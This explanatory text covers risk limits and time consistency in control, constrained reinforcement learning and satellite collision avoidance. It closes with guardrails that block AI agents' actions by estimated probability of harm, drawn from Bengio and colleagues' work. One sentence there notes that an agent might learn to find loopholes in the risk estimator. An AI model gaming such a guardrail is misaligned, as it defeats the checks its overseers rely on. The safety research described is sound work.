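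A fresh limit can also allow too much risk, because the risks of successive stages add up, as they did for the cart driving alongside the line.

A fixed penalty on risk avoids the inconsistency. If the controller counts a sinking as λ hours, it enters the strait when 4 + 0.1λ < 7, which means λ < 30. In the storm, it continues when 2 + 0.2λ < 9, which means λ < 35. Any boat that enters the strait therefore also continues through the storm.

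### Haviv's lottery

*A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) discusses an example by Haviv in which the same thing happens in a constrained Markov decision process. A person has a 10% chance of winning a lottery and then either squanders or saves money. The overall probability of bankruptcy must not exceed 30%.

| Lottery | Choice | Satisfaction | Probability of bankruptcy |
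|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Squander | 50 | 100% |
| Win | Save | 30 | 5% |
| Lose | Squander | 20 | 40% |
| Lose | Save | 10 | 20% |

Before the draw, the best plan is to squander after a win and save after a loss. Its average satisfaction is 14, and its risk is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 20% = 28%, which is within the 30% limit. Saving in both cases gives an average of only 12, and the other two plans exceed the limit. But if the person wins and then applies the 30% limit again, squandering is infeasible because its risk is now 100%. The winner therefore saves, and the average satisfaction falls to 12.

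Chow and Pavone (2013), in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, solve such problems by making the remaining allowance r part of the state. At each step, the planner chooses an action u and an allowance r′ for every state that could come next:

V_k(x, r) = min over u and r′ of c(x, u) + E[V_(k+1)(next x, r′(next x))],
subject to d(x, u) + ρ(r′(next x)) ≤ r.

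Here c is the cost of the step, d is its contribution to the risk, and ρ combines the possible next allowances into one number. When the limit applies to a probability, ρ is the ordinary average. In the lottery, the planner can set an allowance of 100% after a win and 20% after a loss. These average 28%, so the original plan is feasible.

The 2015 paper also gives a formula for updating the allowance during the task. The new allowance is the old one plus the change in the remaining plan's risk. After a win it is 0.3 + 1 − 0.28 = 1.02, which permits anything. After a loss it is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.28 = 0.22, which still rules out squandering. The controller therefore keeps the original plan in both cases. But Chow and Pavone report that the time-consistent optimum is to save in both cases, with a satisfaction of 12. Their recursion doesn't support this, because the plan with a satisfaction of 14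 also satisfies the recursion.

Carrying the allowance forward works for any time-consistent risk measure. Suppose two plans have the same costs up to some later step, and from then on the first is no riskier than the second in any situation that could arise. A time-consistent measure then also rates the first plan as no riskier now. The average has this property, but the variance does not. Chow and Pavone give an example in which the first step costs 0 or 10 with equal probability and the second costs 10, so the total has a variance of 25. If the variance limit is lower than that, the planner has to choose a plan that spends 20 instead of 10 at the second step whenever the first step costs nothing. The total is then always 20, so its variance is zero, but the average cost rises from 15 to 20.

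Conditional value-at-risk of the total over a whole run is also time-inconsistent. Some methods handle this by tracking the share of worst outcomes that still matters, as the lottery planner tracks its allowance. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) show that values computed this way can make a policy's worst cases look better than they are. They also construct a problem in which no single policy that tracks this share is optimal for every starting risk level. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

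### Mission-wide probability of safety

The lottery has one draw and two choices, whereas a machine may replan at every step. In *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, Wang and Gros (2021) propose a simpler way for such a machine to carry the allowance forward. They set a minimum for the mission-wide probability of safety, the probability that the machine stays within its limits at every step of the mission. The remaining probability of safety at any moment is the probability that the current plan keeps the machine safe from its current state to the end of the mission.

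Wang and Gros prove that, if the plan doesn't change, this remaining probability stays the same on average, counting missions that have already failed as zero. In a mission with two stages and an independent 5% risk in each, the initial probability is 90.25%. After the first stage, it is 95% for the missions that survive and zero for the 5% that fail, so the average is still 90.25%. In a single mission, the remaining probability can be much lower than the average. For the boat, it is 80% in a storm and 100% in calm weather.

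Their controller uses this as follows:

1. It measures the state and estimates, by simulation, the remaining probability of safety under the previous plan.
2. It multiplies this estimate by a factor γ, which is at most 1, and uses the result as the minimum for the new plan.
3. It finds the plan with the lowest expected cost that meets this minimum and carries out the first step.

The previous plan always meets the minimum probability of safety, so a feasible plan always exists, even under Gaussian disturbances. The minimum falls after a bad disturbance and rises after a good one. The probability that the whole mission is safe is at least the initial minimum multiplied by all the factors γ. Each replanning can therefore reduce the remaining probability of safety by a small fraction to lower the cost.

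Wang and Gros tested the method on a machine that starts at position −8 and has 11 steps to move towards 0. Its position must stay between −10 and 2 and its velocity between −2 and 2, under Gaussian disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.2. The initial minimum probability of staying within these limits is 98%. With γ = 0.99 at each of the ten replannings, the guaranteed probability is 0.98 × 0.99¹⁰ = 88.63%.

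The machine stayed safe in 99.88% of 100,000 simulated missions, so it failed about a hundredth as often as the guarantee allowed. Wang and Gros attribute this to their sampling method, the scenario approach from the power-grid case. Their formula requires the first plan to be safe under at least 2,482 sampled disturbance sequences. The plans were so cautious that the minimum stayed at about 99% throughout, so the test did not show how the controller behaves when a bad disturbance uses up much of the allowance. The feasibility proof also does not cover the sampled version, because the previous plan can fail under one of the newly drawn sequences.

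Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, examine when a planner can add a penalty on the mission's failure probability and still work backwards one step at a time. They find that this works if the penalty is proportional to that probability, and they suspect that it works in no other case. Their exact method for a hard limit on the mission's failure probability adds a whole function to the state, which makes the computation much more demanding. The Mars planner avoided this by limiting the expected number of violations instead.

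### An action that is safe only if the controller takes it once

A learning algorithm can run into time inconsistency when it looks for one fixed rule. In *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021) want a rule that always takes the same action in the same state, so that engineers can explain its behaviour. In every state, the rule should choose the best-performing action whose failure probability is within the limit, or the least risky action if no action meets the limit.

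The example has four positions in a row: a failure state, state 1, state 2 and the goal. In state 1, the agent chooses left or right and moves in the chosen direction 70% of the time and in the opposite direction otherwise. In state 2, it has no choice, and it reaches the goal 30% of the time and returns to state 1 otherwise. The objective counts only the number of steps, so left is always more attractive because it tends to end the run sooner, usually in failure. The risk limit is 85%.

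| Behaviour in state 1 | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Always right | 59% |
| Right once, then always left | 73% |
| Left once, then always right | 82% |
| Always left | 89% |

A standard algorithm evaluates each action by assuming that the agent will follow the current rule afterwards. If the current rule is "right", going left has a risk of 82%, so the algorithm changes the rule to "left". Going left now has a risk of 89%, because the agent will also go left whenever it returns to state 1. The algorithm therefore changes the rule back to "right", which returns the risk of going left to 82%, and the cycle repeats forever. More accurate estimates do not help, because these risks are already exact.

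The agent could meet the limit by going left once and then always right, but this is not a fixed rule. When the agent returns to state 1, repeating the calculation with a fresh 85% limit gives left again. An agent that goes left every time has a risk of 89%. Choosing at random, the remedy from the Mars landing case, would also work here. An agent that goes left with probability 82% on each visit to state 1 has a risk of almost exactly 85%.

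Lee and colleagues keep the fixed rule but change the test. Under their recursive constraints, an action that fails the test once stays forbidden. In the example, the algorithm rejects "left" after trying it and then settles on "right". Early in learning, however, the estimates are close to random, so this could permanently rule out good actions. They therefore apply the test to increasingly long horizons instead of to successive rounds of learning. They compute the risk of failing within one step, which doesn't depend on the rule, then within two steps, and so on, and an action has to pass at every horizon.

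For going left in state 1, this calculation gives risks of 70%, 70%, 84.7%, 84.7% and 87.8% for horizons of one to five steps. Left first exceeds the risk limit at five steps, so the algorithm chooses "right" at that horizon and every longer one. If the designers stopped at a four-step horizon, the algorithm would accept "left", whose true risk is 89%.

The experiment used a grid with a cliff, in which the agent moves in its chosen direction half the time and in a random direction otherwise. Lee and colleagues ran the standard algorithm for 50 rounds at risk limits between 0 and 1. Over a wide range of limits around 0.8, its rule appeared to meet the limit when the true risk was higher, and its values did not converge. With recursive constraints, 15 rounds and a horizon of 15 steps, the rule converged and met every limit. This is one small problem with known transition probabilities, and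 Lee and colleagues say further experiments are ongoing. They also warn that some settings can make the standard algorithm's instability look like ordinary randomness.

### Oscillation around a cost limit

Most safe reinforcement learning limits an average cost, such as the number of contacts with hazards per run, and learns a price on it during training. After each round, the algorithm updates the price:

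λ ← max{0, λ + K(J − d)},

where J is the measured average cost, d is the limit and K sets the speed of adjustment. While the cost is above the limit, the price keeps rising. It stops only when the cost has fallen to the limit, and by then the price is too high. The cost continues to fall, the policy becomes too cautious, and the price has to come down again.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognise this as integral control, in which a controller reacts to the accumulated past error. A simplified version of their analysis shows why it oscillates. Let e = J − d, and suppose that the cost falls at a rate g(λ − λ*), where λ* is the price that would hold it steady. If λ rises at the rate Ke, then

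e″ = −gKe,

which is the equation of a spring without friction. If the controller also adds a term Pe to the price, the equation becomes e″ = −gPe′ − gKe, and the new term acts as friction. In their full equations, the curvature of the objective and the constraint already provides some friction.

The method uses PID control, a standard engineering technique, to set the penalty weight. The weight is the sum of three terms, which are proportional to the current excess cost, the accumulated excess and the latest rise in cost. The third term reacts before the cost reaches the limit, and it ignores falls in cost so that it doesn't slow them down.

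The tests used simulated robots in Safety Gym, from a simple point to a four-legged robot with 12 joints. With the usual update, the cost oscillated or overshot in most environments. Increasing K alone eventually removed the oscillation, but it made the penalty weight swing between extremes and lowered the reward. Adding the proportional term damped the oscillation and kept the reward high over a wide range of K. In one test, the derivative term also removed the initial overshoot.

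These oscillations occur during training, so they matter most if a real robot learns by trial and error, or if engineers stop training when the risk happens to be high. Tuning could not remove them in the three-policy example from the Mars landing case. The risky policy C makes the penalty on risk rise past 300, where the learner switches to the risk-free policy A, and A makes the penalty fall again. The average risk over training is about 1%, as with the coin toss, but the last policy is either A or C. Neural-network policies usually choose actions at random and change gradually, so they can settle between such extremes.

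Later work confirms both the problem and the benefit of damping. In the benchmark *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), methods that learn a penalty weight oscillated more than methods that project each new policy back towards the feasible set. Policies trained with PID control of the weight earned similar rewards to those trained with the usual update and were strongly unsafe less often. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes oscillation as a serious issue for methods that learn the weight. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID with a controller that estimates and compensates for whatever pushes the cost away from its target. It reports less oscillation, but only in simulation.

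Learning a separate Lagrange multiplier for every state makes the problem worse. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this partly to the neural network that stores the multipliers, which can wrongly penalise safe areas next to hazards. The paper adds a quadratic penalty to stabilise the learning.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study the Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily cost is penalized. For a fixed policy, the exact optimal multiplier is zero when the average cost is below the limit and the highest permitted value when it is above. A tiny change in cost near the limit can therefore switch the multiplier from one extreme to the other. Adding a quadratic term makes the multiplier rise gradually, but only after the cost has passed the limit.

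Their method reacts earlier by adding a second average cost, m, which gives more weight to runs with a high reward after the penalty. It keeps the penalty multiplier at zero only while J + m is at most d. If J and m are about equal, the multiplier starts to rise when J reaches half the limit. The multiplier changes by at most β times the change in J + m, so a small change in the cost no longer causes a jump. For policies stored as tables, Yu and colleagues prove that training converges if the policy and the multiplier react weakly enough to each other.

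When training settles at a price between the two extremes, the cost satisfies

J + m = d + λ/β.

The cost therefore equals the limit only if λ/β equals m, so the right β depends on λ, which the designers don't know in advance. If β is too large, the policy is too cautious, and if it is too small, the policy exceeds the limit. On HASARD, a benchmark in which agents see first-person images, one version of the method earned a higher average reward than the human baseline in 6 of 18 settings while meeting the cost limit. In four of those six, its average cost was also lower than the human baseline's.

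## Satellite operators' collision-probability thresholds

Satellite operators apply a collision-probability threshold every day. Before a conjunction, which is a close pass between two objects in orbit, the operator estimates the probability that they will collide and moves the satellite if the estimate is above the threshold. Operators receive several estimates for each conjunction, each based on newer tracking data than the last.

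US Space Command compares the predicted paths of satellites with its catalogue of tracked objects every eight hours. NASA's handbook of best practices (2026) tells operators to act on the estimate they have at the "maneuver commitment point", the last moment to decide in time. At the European Space Agency (ESA), this point is about one day before the closest approach. The first warning usually comes one or two days before that, according to *Risk reduction and collision risk thresholds for missions operated at ESA* (Merz, Bastida Virgili and Braun). Repeated threshold crossings before the commitment point take up staff time but no fuel.

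An early manoeuvre can be small because a slight change in speed has days to move the satellite away. A late one has to be larger, but an operator who waits may find that no manoeuvre is needed, because most conjunctions drop to a low risk as tracking improves. NASA gives no fixed rule for when to manoeuvre and notes that staffing often determines the timing.

If the satellite moves, NASA recommends cutting the estimated collision probability to about a thirtieth of the threshold without pushing any other conjunction above the threshold. This margin works like hysteresis because a slightly worse estimate afterwards does not require a second manoeuvre.

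### Current thresholds and manoeuvre counts

| Operator | Threshold per conjunction | Additional rules |
|---|---|---|
| NASA | 1 in 10,000 | Cautious missions may use 1 in 100,000. Operators also act if the predicted miss distance is below the combined radius of the two objects. |
| ESA | At most 1 in 10,000 | In congested orbits, the threshold must be low enough to remove 90% of the collision risk. |
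| SpaceX (Starlink) | 3 in 10 million | Satellites also move on the basis of miss distance. |

The ESA row comes from ESA's guidelines explaining its debris rules, *ESA Space Debris Mitigation Requirements*, which ESA (2023) approved in October of that year. The Starlink row comes from a report that SpaceX (2026) filed with the US Federal Communications Commission in July. Merz and colleagues call 1 in 10,000 a quasi-standard that operators presumably often adopt without scrutiny.

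Starlink's manoeuvre counts have quadrupled in 18 months.

| Six months to the end of | Starlink avoidance manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

*Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (Advanced Television, 2025) gives the first two figures, and *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* gives the third. The last figure is the sum of the 65,137 manoeuvres by first-generation satellites and 142,015 by second-generation satellites in SpaceX's filing. These two counts come to about 36 and 46 manoeuvres per satellite per year.

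The manoeuvre counts do not show how much more dangerous the orbits have become. In *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, de Selding points out that the rise is hard to interpret because SpaceX lowered its threshold during the period in which the count almost tripled. The number of satellites also affects the total. Traffic is still responsible for part of the rise. The ten objects that Starlink satellites avoided most often in the latest period were all other operators' satellites and accounted for 13,541 manoeuvres.

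### How better tracking can cross the threshold twice

Suppose that two objects have a combined radius R of 20 metres and that the operator expects them to miss each other by d = 1 kilometre. The operator's estimate of their relative position has a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ in each direction across the line of approach. They collide if the true miss distance is below R. When σ is much larger than R, the probability is approximately

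P ≈ R²/(2σ²) × exp(−d²/(2σ²)).

| σ | Estimated probability | Decision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 m | 21 in a million | ignore |
| 707 m | 147 in a million | manoeuvre |
| 300 m | 8.6 in a million | ignore |

If tracking improves from the first row to the last and the predicted miss distance stays at 1 kilometre, the decision changes from ignore to manoeuvre and back to ignore, because the estimated collision probability is above the threshold only while σ is between about 480 and 1,180 metres.

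As σ grows, the exponential factor rises because a collision becomes more compatible with the estimate, but the factor R²/(2σ²) falls because the probability spreads over a larger area, leaving less of it in the 20-metre collision circle. Once σ exceeds d/√2, which is 707 metres here, further growth in σ lowers the collision probability. Engineers call this probability dilution.

Dilution can therefore make a satellite appear safer when the operator knows less about its position. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, contrast this with a case where more spread reduces the actual risk. If two satellites are certain to collide and one fires a badly controlled thruster in a random direction, a stronger push makes a collision less likely because it changes the satellite's path. Poorer tracking data, by contrast, change only the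 estimate of the path.

Errors in σ can also hide a risk without any dilution. SpaceX complains that some operators publish over-optimistic uncertainties for their own satellites. If the true σ in the example is 707 metres and an operator reports 300 metres, the estimated collision probability is 8.6 in a million instead of 147 in a million, and neither operator moves its satellite.

The estimate also depends on the combined radius R, which operators choose in different ways. ESA's operations centre uses the smallest sphere around the satellite's centre of mass that contains the whole satellite, including its solar panels. Some operators use smaller spheres. Since the probability is proportional to R², reducing R from 20 metres to 10 would lower the highest estimate in the table from 147 to 37 in a million, and the conjunction would never reach the threshold, whatever the quality of the tracking.

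### Why most alerts disappear

The table keeps the predicted miss distance fixed at 1 kilometre, but new tracking data also change that distance, usually by about as much as the old σ. Suppose the operator has the middle estimate, 147 in a million, and new data will reduce σ from 707 to 300 metres. The estimate will then stay above the threshold only if the new miss distance is below about 750 metres. If the stated uncertainties are right, this happens in about 21% of cases, so about four in five such alerts lapse at the next update.

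Estimates rise above the threshold less often than they fall below it. When σ falls from 3,000 to 707 metres, an initial estimate of 21 in a million rises above the threshold about 7% of the time, and otherwise the operator never has to act.

If the uncertainties are realistic, the average of all possible later estimates of the collision probability equals the present estimate. With perfect tracking, about one in 6,800 conjunctions estimated at 147 in a million would turn out to be a collision, and the rest would be misses. An alert that disappears therefore does not show that the first estimate was wrong.

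In a 2021 case study, ESA reports that about once a month, a satellite such as one of its Sentinels reaches the collision probability at which analysts inform the flight team, but it manoeuvres only about once every four months. If both decisions used the same threshold, three in four alerts would lapse. The actual share may be smaller, because the threshold for informing the team may be lower than the one for moving the satellite.

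### False confidence

Balch and colleagues argue that dilution is a symptom of a deeper problem. If two satellites are on a collision course and σ is ten times their combined radius, the estimated probability of collision cannot exceed 0.5%, even when the predicted miss distance is zero. The operator is then at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe, regardless of the tracking data. The paper notes that ratios above ten are normal, because σ is usually hundreds of metres and satellites are metres across.

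The formula for P gives the consequence for a threshold ε. In a head-on collision the true miss distance is zero, so the predicted one is pure tracking error. The factor exp(−d²/(2σ²)) is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The operator misses the collision if this factor is too small to lift P above ε, which has a probability of

2εσ²/R²,

or 1 if the expression is larger than that. Balch and colleagues computed the same quantity numerically for an earlier NASA threshold of 4.4 in 10,000.

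| σ divided by R | Collisions flagged at 4.4 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 91.2% |
| 20 | 64.8% |
| above about 34 | none |

For two objects with a combined radius of 5 metres, no approach can reach the threshold while σ is above 170 metres. With NASA's current threshold of 1 in 10,000, this limit rises to about 350 metres.

Their false confidence theorem states that every method that turns data into a probability density for an unknown fixed quantity has this weakness somewhere. Choose any level of belief below 100% and any frequency below 100%. There is then a false statement about the quantity to which the method will give at least that much belief at least that often. The proof has three steps:

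1. For nearly all data sets, the density stays below some maximum height.
2. Draw a region around the true value that is so small that, even at this height, it holds very little probability.
3. The statement "the value lies outside this region" is false, but it receives nearly all the probability.

The theorem holds however good the data are, because the region can always be made smaller, but a region that small often has no practical importance. A surveyor who measures a field's length to within a centimetre will give high probability to the false statement that the length is not within a micrometre of its true value, but nobody will act on it. Balch and colleagues accept that analysts have to check case by case whether the affected statements matter. They do matter for satellites, because the small region around the true value is the set of outcomes that count as a collision.

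Balch and colleagues' broader conclusion, that frequentist statisticians are right about such probabilities and Bayesians wrong, is harder to accept. A Bayesian can reply that the estimate correctly gives the share of conjunctions with the same predicted miss and σ that end in a collision. If true miss distances are spread evenly and the stated σ is correct, that share is 21 in a million for a predicted miss of 1 kilometre and σ = 3,000 metres. Balch and colleagues instead count how many of the conjunctions that will end in a collision the operator notices, which is none at σ = 3,000 metres and a threshold of 1 in 10,000.

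An operator deciding whether to spend fuel avoiding one pass needs the collision probability for that pass. Estimating how many collisions a threshold will prevent requires the reduction in total risk over the satellite's life. When data are poor, an operator using a threshold can be right to ignore each pass and still not reduce the total risk, because many small risks add up.

NASA still recommends collision probability as the main measure. It describes the method of Balch and colleagues as one of several that are generally considered more conservative, and leaves operators free to adopt them. It considers a threshold of 1 in 10,000 to have historically been a sustainable balance between safety and the burden on missions. NASA handles poor data with a separate check. If the tracking of an object is too old to support a prediction, NASA advises that operators should normally not manoeuvre,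 because doing so could make the situation worse. This check does not reduce the collision risk.

### Waiting for better data

Better tracking helps the threshold separate dangerous passes from harmless ones. Merz and colleagues used ESA's models of debris and tracking to calculate how many manoeuvres a large satellite at about 600 kilometres needs each year, and how much of the risk from catalogued objects those manoeuvres remove.

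| Age of the tracking data at closest approach | Threshold | Manoeuvres per year | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 95% |
| Half a day | 1 in 10,000 | 1.7 | more than 98% |
| Half a day | 5 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 95% |

An operator that can decide within half a day can remove the same risk as one that needs two days, with about a quarter of the manoeuvres. But its staff, ground stations and spacecraft must be ready at short notice, and its late manoeuvres are larger.

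The quality of the catalogue matters more than its age. For a satellite near 800 kilometres, an operator with accurate data can remove almost all the risk with a few manoeuvres a year. With the coarser orbital data that the US publishes for general use, the operator must either make an impractical number of manoeuvres or accept a risk reduction of less than half. Tracking more objects can also increase the workload. Merz and colleagues expected a new US radar to enlarge the catalogue roughly tenfold, which would mean far more manoeuvres at the same threshold. They describe raising the threshold as the methodologically correct but somewhat unsatisfying response.

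### Lower thresholds and more cautious rules

Other remedies change the rule instead of the data. One is a lower threshold, like SpaceX's. Another is a maximum-probability rule: when σ is large enough for dilution, the operator replaces the estimated probability with the highest value that any σ would give for the same predicted miss distance, R²/(e·d²), where e ≈ 2.718. At d = 1 kilometre, this is 147 in a million, so the operator would manoeuvre in the case in the first row of the earlier table as well as the one in the second.

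Balch and colleagues propose a third rule. The operator draws a region around each object's predicted position that contains the true position with a stated confidence, and manoeuvres if the regions overlap or come within the objects' combined radius of each other. If the regions extend four standard deviations in each direction, the confidence is 99.9% for each object. Balch and colleagues prove that this limits collisions to 0.227% of conjunctions, provided the tracking errors are Gaussian, unbiased and of the stated size.

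The next table applies the four rules to the 20-metre example. Each cell gives the predicted miss distance below which the operator manoeuvres, followed by the share of head-on collisions that the rule fails to flag. For the overlapping regions, both objects have the same uncertainty.

| Rule | σ = 300 m | σ = 707 m | σ = 3,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 1 in 10,000 | 750 m; 4.5% | 1,180 m; 25% | never; 100% |
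| Maximum-probability rule, 1 in 10,000 | 750 m; 4.5% | 1,180 m; 25% | 1,210 m; 92% |
| Threshold of 3 in 10 million | 1,270 m; 0.01% | 2,680 m; 0.08% | 8,800 m; 1.4% |
| Overlapping four-σ regions | 1,720 m; almost none | 4,020 m; almost none | 17,000 m; almost none |

The maximum-probability rule does little for the case it was meant to solve. At σ = 3,000 metres, two objects on a collision course usually have a predicted miss distance of several kilometres, but the rule triggers only below 1.2 kilometres. Balch and colleagues doubted the rule on general grounds but did not reject it.

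A lower threshold detects collisions better than they suggest. They call the pursuit of small probabilities unproductive, and their figures support this at a threshold of 4.4 in 10,000. At Starlink's lower threshold, the rule still flags more than 98% of head-on collisions when σ is 150 times the combined radius. It stops detecting them only when σ exceeds about 1,300 times the combined radius.

If passes are spread evenly, the number of manoeuvres grows with the square of the distance at which the operator reacts. Starlink's threshold would therefore cause about 3 times as many manoeuvres as a threshold of 1 in 10,000 when σ = 300 metres, and about 5 times as many when σ = 707 metres. The overlap rule would cause about 5 and 12 times as many, respectively. Its guarantee of 0.227% is also very loose in this example, where the rule misses about one head-on collision in nine million, so smaller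 regions would often be enough.

Starlink makes 36 to 46 manoeuvres per satellite per year, compared with about three for a Sentinel. The threshold cannot explain the whole difference, because the satellites fly in different traffic and SpaceX adds its own rules on miss distance. SpaceX describes the manoeuvres as a considerable cost. Operators whose satellites carry little propellant, or whose instruments must stop during a manoeuvre, may not be able to manoeuvre that often.

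ESA's requirement for congested orbits adjusts the threshold to the data. If passes are spread evenly, the expression 2εσ²/R² also gives the share of the total risk that a threshold leaves in place. Removing 90% of the risk then requires

ε = 0.1 × R²/(2σ²),

which is 220 in a million at σ = 300 metres and 2.2 in a million at σ = 3,000 metres. ESA's upper limit of 100 in a million would apply in the first case. In both cases the 90% rule amounts to a manoeuvre whenever the predicted miss distance is below 2.15σ, so it is itself a rule about a confidence region. Data that are ten times worse require 100 times as many manoeuvres for the same protection.

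Balch and colleagues object that no single threshold gives a consistent detection rate, because σ differs at every conjunction. ESA's method only partly addresses this objection. Its centre runs the calculation for several data ages and catalogue accuracies and picks a threshold that achieves 90% in all or most of them, but then uses that threshold for the whole mission.

### When both satellites can move

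A threshold is simple to apply to debris, which cannot manoeuvre. If both objects are active satellites, each operator may see the same estimate cross its threshold and order a manoeuvre. NASA warns that the two manoeuvres together can put the satellites on a worse course than if neither had moved. It recommends that the operators agree on which satellite will move and that the other keep to its published path until the pass is over.

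Unequal thresholds may settle this question in practice. Starlink's threshold is more than 300 times lower than the usual 1 in 10,000, so a Starlink satellite will often have moved before the other operator's estimate reaches that level. SpaceX reports that other operators' satellites manoeuvred to avoid its own fewer than 20 times in six months, not counting manoeuvres made under agreements on who moves when. When another satellite crosses the orbits that Starlink uses, its operator is typically responsible for any early manoeuvre, and Starlink takes over closer to the pass if the risk remains.

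## AI agents that act on probability cutoffs

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions, such as running code, sending messages or moving a robot arm. Many current agents use large language models, which generate text by predicting one word or word fragment (a token) at a time. A guardrail, a check that runs before each action, can block any action whose estimated probability of harm is above a limit, much as an operator applies a probability limit to close passes. Philosophers have debated a different use of cutoffs, in which a decision maker ignores every outcome whose probability is below some small number.

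### A harm limit when nobody knows the true model

The storeroom robot's designers could calculate its risk because they had a formula for its errors. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers an agent without such a formula. The paper starts from a set of theories about the world and assumes that one of them is true, but nobody knows which. Each theory gives its own probability that an action will cause harm. Bayes' rule gives each theory a weight that depends on its initial weight and on how well it has predicted the data so far.

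They compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If that member is in the minority, a vote can approve a dangerous action. Using the highest risk estimate would be safe, but one far-fetched theory could then block every action. Their guardrail therefore uses the highest estimate among the plausible theories. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it.

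Suppose there are four theories.

| Theory | Weight | Share of combined weight so far | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100% | 0.1% |
| B | 20% | 22% | 0.5% |
| C | 8% | 8.2% | 3% |
| D | 2% | 2% | 40% |

With α = 10%, only A and B count, so the estimate is 0.5% and the action meets a 1% limit. With α = 5%, C also counts and the estimate is 3%. With α = 1%, D counts too and the estimate is 40%. The weighted average of all four is 1.2%, two thirds of which comes from D.

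Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is small enough, the true probability of harm stays at or below this estimate at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number δ is the designer's choice, and α must be less than δ times the true theory's initial weight. The proof has three steps:

1. As data arrive, the inverse of the true theory's weight does not rise on average.
2. The probability that this inverse ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ. Otherwise, the true theory always keeps at least δ times its initial weight.
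3. No group of theories has a combined weight above 100%, so the true theory's share stays above α and its estimate is always among those the guardrail considers.

The guarantee can require a very small α. For example, if there are 1,024 equally likely theories and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.005%. The guardrail then has to account for almost every theory that the data have not practically ruled out.

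The proof allows the agent's own actions to influence the data it sees. If the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the agent can use a simpler rule, based on the theory with the highest product of weight and probability of harm. This rule is safe after enough data, but the designer cannot tell from the result how much is enough.

The share α is itself a cutoff, so the bound can jump. If α is 2% and new data lower D's weight from 2.01% to 1.99%, the estimate falls from 40% to 3%, and an action that was blocked under a 10% limit becomes permitted. The weighted average would change by only about 0.01 percentage points. But the average can be low even when the true theory predicts harm, if many theories that predict little or no harm hold most of the weight, much as poor tracking data can lower a satellite's calculated collision probability.

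### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. Each of the ten actions has ten random yes-or-no features. A hidden list determines which features earn a reward, and each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists is a theory. The bandit explodes if a single reward exceeds a threshold, set at roughly the expected highest average reward among the ten actions. The actions with the highest average rewards are therefore the most dangerous. An episode lasts up to 25 steps but ends early if the bandit explodes or the guardrail rejects every action.

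Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail and varied the limit on the probability of harm. One guardrail calculated the exact probability of harm from the true theory. With a low limit it allowed almost no explosions, but with a limit of 10% explosions were common. Bengio and colleagues point out that 25 actions with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of an explosion. Keeping the total risk of 25 actions at 10% would require a limit of about 0.42% per action.

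The guardrail that used the weighted average had no explosions at low limits and many at higher ones. It generally earned less than the guardrail that knew the truth. The results for the plausible-theories guardrail depended strongly on α:

- With α close to 1, it rarely rejected an action, and explosions were frequent.
- With α close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so both explosions and rewards were low.
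- In between, it performed much like the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

The theorem's lower bound on how often the estimate is high enough is 1 − 1,024α, which guarantees nothing once α reaches about 0.1%. In the simulation, the estimate was high enough far more often than that, but this good overall record came from less dangerous actions. At large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true risk of 50%.

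Real agents have to consider many more than 1,024 theories. Bengio and colleagues list open problems, including computing the weights, finding the cautious theory quickly enough, and allowing for errors in the computed probabilities. An agent might also learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

### From single actions to a whole deployment

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guardrail of this kind for more capable agents. It would use a "Scientist AI", a system trained to explain and predict events but not to pursue goals. The system would consider the plausible interpretations of a safety rule and estimate the probability that another AI's action violates at least one of them. If the estimate is above a threshold, the guardrail would reject the action, and a simpler AI or a person could take over.

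The proposal adds a cutoff for very unlikely premises. The probability of harm given a premise is the probability of both divided by the probability of the premise. If the premise has a probability of one in a billion, an error of that size in the numerator can move the answer from 0% to 100%. The guardrail would therefore reject questions with such premises, especially where harm could result.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the idea mathematically. Their guardrail decides whether to release a prediction by comparing the probability of harm if it is released, p₁, with the probability if it is withheld, p₀. It withholds the prediction when the increase in log-odds,

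ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)),

reaches a threshold. The table shows how a threshold of 1 would work.

| Risk if withheld | Risk if released | Increase in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2.31 | withhold |
| 10% | 11% | 0.11 | release |
| 10% | 20% | 0.81 | release |

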